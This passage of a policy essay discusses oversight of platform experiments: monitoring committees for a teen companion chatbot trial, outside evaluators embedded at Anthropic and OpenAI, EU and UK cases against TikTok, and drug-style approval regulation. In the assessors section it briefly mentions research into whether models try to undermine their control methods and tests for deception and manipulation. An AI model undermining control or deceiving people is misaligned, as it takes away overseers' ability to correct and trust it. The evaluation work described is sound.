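A committee can also consider evidence that is not part of a stopping boundary. Suppose that after two months of the companion trial there have been 236 serious events in the chatbot group and 200 in the control group. The 236 events are below the boundary of 245, so the trial would continue under the plan. But if most of the extra events were among 13- and 14-year-olds, and the chatbot group was also sleeping less, a committee could recommend withdrawing the chatbot from the younger teenagers at once. If the count reached 245 because one hospital had recorded the same admissions twice, the committee could find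 the mistake before the company abandoned a harmless feature.

Platforms could use such committees, and Nyhan and colleagues' election experiment already used a stopping rule from medicine. The difficulty is giving the committees enough authority. A drug trial's committee normally only makes recommendations, which the sponsor can reject, but an ethics committee and a regulator will usually hear about the rejection. A platform answers to neither, so its committee would need a written right to publish any recommendation the company rejected, and members whose fees did not depend on the company's goodwill. A single standing committee could cover all of a platform's major trials, which would also help it notice when several small harms add up.

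### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In late 2026 two AI companies let outsiders examine their work from inside. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic wants its evaluators to be independent, which includes owning no shares in the company. METR publishes its own findings, which Anthropic cannot veto, though it can require some redactions.

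METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR was allowed to say that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers could therefore see how much was missing, but had to take much of the reasoning on trust.

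OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November with four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays before publication. The assessors' tasks are narrower than an employee's access would suggest:

- Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them under control, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains. Apollo considers its right to describe the limits of its access publicly an essential part of the agreement.
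- Transluce staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

OpenAI's Sam Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), but welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI admitted them voluntarily.

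These arrangements are a real improvement on having no outsiders, but they do not replace a data monitoring committee. Apollo and Transluce will study how models behave, not how months of conversation affect users. An assessor assigned for six weeks could not observe a harm that takes three months to appear. For the companion feature, a company could give outsiders the same kind of access to the trial's records for as long as the trial ran. The right to say what they were not allowed to see would also be worth copying.

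### Assessing risks before a launch in the EU

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) places its strictest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. *European Commission opens proceedings against TikTok* (Lacourt, 2024) summarises the two most relevant articles. Article 34 requires these platforms to assess systemic risks from their design and use, including serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being. They must also do this before launching functions likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures.

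However, a platform does not need the Commission's permission to launch, and Article 34 does not explicitly require the assessment to include an experiment. A company could comply with a carefully reasoned document and no data on how the feature affects people, if the Commission accepted its reasoning. Companies also make the initial judgment about which launches would have a "critical impact", though a companion chatbot for millions of teenagers surely would.

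### TikTok Lite

TikTok tested the limits of this duty in April 2024, when it launched a separate app, TikTok Lite, in France and Spain. Users over 18 could earn points by watching videos, liking content, following creators and inviting friends, then exchange the points for vouchers or TikTok's own currency. Eunews (2024) put the maximum reward at 0.36 euros a day, or about 131 euros a year.

The European Commission feared that paying people to watch videos would encourage addictive behaviour. It also doubted that TikTok could keep children out, because it suspected that the app had no effective age checks. The case then moved quickly:

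1. On 17 April, the Commission gave TikTok 24 hours to provide its risk assessment for the new app, and until 26 April to describe its safeguards.
2. On 22 April, after TikTok had missed the deadline for the assessment, the Commission opened formal proceedings and threatened to suspend the rewards. Thierry Breton, the commissioner in charge, said that TikTok had failed to provide "compelling proof of its safety".
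3. Two days later, TikTok suspended the rewards programme in the EU itself.
4. On 5 August, the Commission accepted TikTok's commitments and made them legally binding. As European Commission's *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU* (2024) sets out, TikTok agreed to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently and not to launch another that would get around the withdrawal.

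According to EU Reporter (2024), this was the first case the Commission closed under the DSA, 105 days after opening it. TikTok told Fortune (2024) it was pleased to have reached an amicable resolution. The Commission did not fine TikTok or formally find that it had broken the law, but breaking the commitments would itself break the law and could lead to a fine.

TikTok pointed to a risk assessment dated 31 March 2024, which it said it had made before offering the app in the "trial markets" of Spain and France. The Commission's decision, as quoted in a public request for documents (Mateescu, 2025, *Document related to the COMMISSION DECISION of 5.8.2024 Tik Tok*), calls this a preliminary assessment.

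TikTok was therefore staging its rollout by country. The Commission's response shows that starting in two countries does not postpone the duty to assess risks until the full launch. But the case produced no evidence about whether the rewards caused compulsive use, so the next platform with a similar idea will still have to guess at its effect. TikTok could have tested this by offering the rewards to a random half of the adults who installed the app and comparing how often the two groups opened it at night. The Commission was probably right to act without waiting for such a test, since users lost at most 36 cents a day and the company had not shown that the programme was safe.

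### The case against TikTok's design

The Commission had opened a broader investigation of TikTok in February 2024. It issued preliminary findings on addictive design in February 2026, on the protection of minors in July and on the "For You" feed in November.

The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) objects to infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations. According to the Commission, TikTok's assessment ignored important signs of compulsive use, including how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. The Commission also thought TikTok's screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss to help much.

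The November findings concern what the Commission calls "rabbit holes". The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* explains that the feed recommends more of whatever a person interacts with, even videos about sadness, isolation or body image. The harm is structural in Lubin and Gilbert's sense, because each video could be acceptable alone.

*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examined TikTok's own risk report for 2025. TikTok uses software to avoid showing too many similar videos in a row on subjects that could become harmful through repetition. It rated the remaining risk as "Medium", partly because of how many rule-breaking videos it had removed. But the software handles videos that do not break the rules, so the number of removals does not show whether it works. TikTok also measured its tools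 for users by how many people adopted them, without showing that the tools helped.

A randomised trial could fill this gap. TikTok could give a random group of teenagers a stricter limit on repeated subjects, then compare them with teenagers under the usual limit on how many sad videos they saw in a row, how late they stayed on the app and how they felt. The results would be much better evidence under Article 35 than a count of removals.

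Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that TikTok called the February findings "categorically false" and promised to challenge them. A fine could reach 6% of the global turnover of its parent company, ByteDance. ByteDance reportedly hoped for sales of up to $186 billion in 2025, which could put the maximum fine at about $11 billion. Martin (2026) notes in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that the November findings are not final and that TikTok can examine the evidence before it responds.

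The TikTok Lite case took 105 days to resolve, while the broader case had lasted more than two and a half years by November 2026 without a final decision. One likely reason is that TikTok Lite was new and easy for TikTok to give up, whereas the feed is the core of its business. This is an argument for assessing a feature before people and revenue depend on it.

### The UK duty to assess significant changes

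The UK's Online Safety Act similarly requires services where users share content to assess how a significant change to their design or operation would affect the risk of illegal content before they make it. If children are likely to use the service, it must also assess the risk of content that is harmful to them. Unlike the strictest EU duties, these apply to small services as well as large ones. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine services up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

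"Significant change" covers more launches than "critical impact", and Ofcom's guidance treats effects on vulnerable groups such as children as one sign that a change is significant. The guidance also lists product test results as evidence a service can use. But a service can complete its assessment without running an experiment, and Ofcom does not have to approve it before the launch. The duty also focuses on content, which makes it poorly suited to structural harm, since a chatbot that never produces a harmful message could still keep teenagers awake.

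### Who can see the results of experiments

EU rules that took effect on 29 October 2025 let approved researchers request data from the largest platforms, as Agence Europe's *DSA* (2025) reports. The introduction to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) lists the results of A/B tests among the data they can request. Researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they need the data to study systemic risks in the EU.

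The rules therefore cover experiment results, but with several limits. Researchers have to know what to request, and the data catalogues that platforms should publish do not have to be complete. According to a comment on the draft rules at Tech Policy Press, platforms were likely to resist by citing privacy or intellectual property. Thorburn and colleagues thought it unlikely that the DSA would let researchers request data that a platform could produce only by running a new experiment. Researchers may obtain thousands of results about clicks but few about mood or sleep, because few existing tests measure either.

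The DSA's separate provisions on audits may offer more. Large platforms must pay for an independent audit every year, and the audit rules define an auditor's "tests" to include experiments. Thorburn and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it was not yet clear whether this covered randomised trials, or whether auditors would use the power. They also doubted that US law could require platforms to run experiments for outsiders, because a court might treat a forced change to a feed as a violation of free speech.

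A company that may have to hand over its results has a reason not to measure harm, as Thorburn and colleagues also describe. Giving outsiders some power to start experiments would help. So would requiring companies to measure harm, as Lubin and colleagues propose for court settlements, because companies could then not protect themselves by staying ignorant.

### Should platforms need approval?

Some people want a regulator to approve AI products as the FDA approves drugs. *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024) defines approval regulation as a system in which the regulator requires a company to experiment on a product before selling it, then uses the results to decide whether to allow the sale. The DSA doesn't meet this definition, since it guarantees neither the experiment nor the veto.

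A regulator usually demands stronger evidence than a company would, so the company runs more and better trials. A drug company will also need approval for its next product, so it has a reason to be honest with the regulator about the current one. A platform that launches a major feature every few months would have the same reason if it needed a regulator's approval.

Carpenter nevertheless doubts that the model fits the most advanced AI systems, because it depends on conditions that took most of a century to establish in drug regulation. A platform feature such as the companion chatbot meets some of these conditions better than those systems do.

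| Condition | Drugs | Advanced AI models | The companion feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator can define the product | Yes, as a molecule | Poorly, because people can adapt models into new ones | Only briefly, because the company keeps updating it |
| It can identify the company | Yes | Mostly, while few companies can afford to build them | Yes |
| It can list and count the harms | Mostly | Poorly, especially for disasters that have never happened | Fairly well, using mood scores and serious events |
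| It can observe the experiments | Yes, because the law requires registration | Not reliably | Not yet, but the company already records them |

The entries for the companion feature are not Carpenter's, and the second row could change for advanced models if they became cheap to build. The third row matters most. Carpenter's essay is about catastrophic risks, for which nobody has good statistics and a control group would be little use, since a disaster could harm everyone. Slow harm to teenagers' mood is common enough to measure. It is also diffuse: no doctor could say which teenager's low mood came from the chatbot, but a randomised comparison can detect the harm without identifying individual cases.

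Frequent updates are a more serious obstacle. If the company updated the chatbot every week and had to test each version on 2 million teenagers for five months, about 22 trials would be running at once. They would need 44 million teenagers, more than four times as many as use the app, unless each teenager took part in several trials. The company would also have written about 22 newer versions by the time one passed.

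US law on medical devices offers a partial answer. Since 2022, it has allowed the FDA to approve a plan for future changes along with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without further approval if it follows the plan. A regulator could similarly approve the companion feature along with a list of permitted changes, such as new languages and error corrections. A new underlying AI model or longer memory would need a new trial.

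The comparison with drugs is also weak because chatbot use has no fixed dose. A doctor prescribes a set amount of a drug, but teenagers decide how long to talk to a chatbot, and the company can influence that decision. Suppose the chatbot raises the average PHQ-8 score by 0.2 points when teenagers use it for 20 minutes a day, and harm is proportional to use. A new notification that doubled their use would raise the harm to 0.4 points, above the 0.3-point margin, even if the chatbot's replies stayed the same. An approval would therefore have to limit average use, or require a new trial if use rose by more than an agreed amount.

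Requiring approval could also protect large companies from smaller competitors. An app with 1 million teenagers could never produce the evidence about serious events that the companion app could. A regulator would have to accept weaker evidence from small companies or keep them out of the market. Accepting weaker evidence is better while few people use their products, provided that companies must run larger trials as they gain users.

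Approval doesn't guarantee later follow-up either. Carpenter cites a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, their manufacturers had completed only 26 of 85 promised follow-up studies and submitted another 8 for review. For drugs approved between 2013 and 2016, more than seven in ten follow-up commitments were late by the end of 2020. A company that promised to run a live test of the chatbot after release would probably be no more reliable if it faced no penalty for breaking the promise. The regulator could instead approve the chatbot for 12 months and let the approval lapse unless the company submitted the test results.

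Later proposals have aimed to be easier to introduce. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue that many AI risks become visible only in use, which limits what any test before release can find. They propose a government system for reporting harmful events. It would require reports of a narrow set of severe events and accept voluntary reports of milder ones, to avoid collecting too many trivial cases. They also note how small regulators are. The US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million in 2024, while Amazon's investment in Anthropic alone was $4 billion.

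Such a system would suit harms that hardly ever happen without the product, such as a chatbot telling a teenager to stop taking prescribed medicine. A few reports would justify an investigation. The system would work badly for harms that are already common, such as admissions for self-harm, where a regulator would still need a control group.

Requiring full approval for every feature would be impractical, but there is a good case for requiring it for a few, such as companion chatbots for children, where the harm could be serious and a trial could measure it. Carpenter suggests that governments can learn from lighter rules first, and the history of US drug law supports this. In 1906 Congress let the government remove dangerous drugs from sale. From 1938 manufacturers had to submit new drugs for review before selling them, and from 1962 they also had to provide explicit proof that the drugs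 worked. A government could begin by making large platforms register trials of features for children and report the results, then use what it learned to decide which features should need approval.
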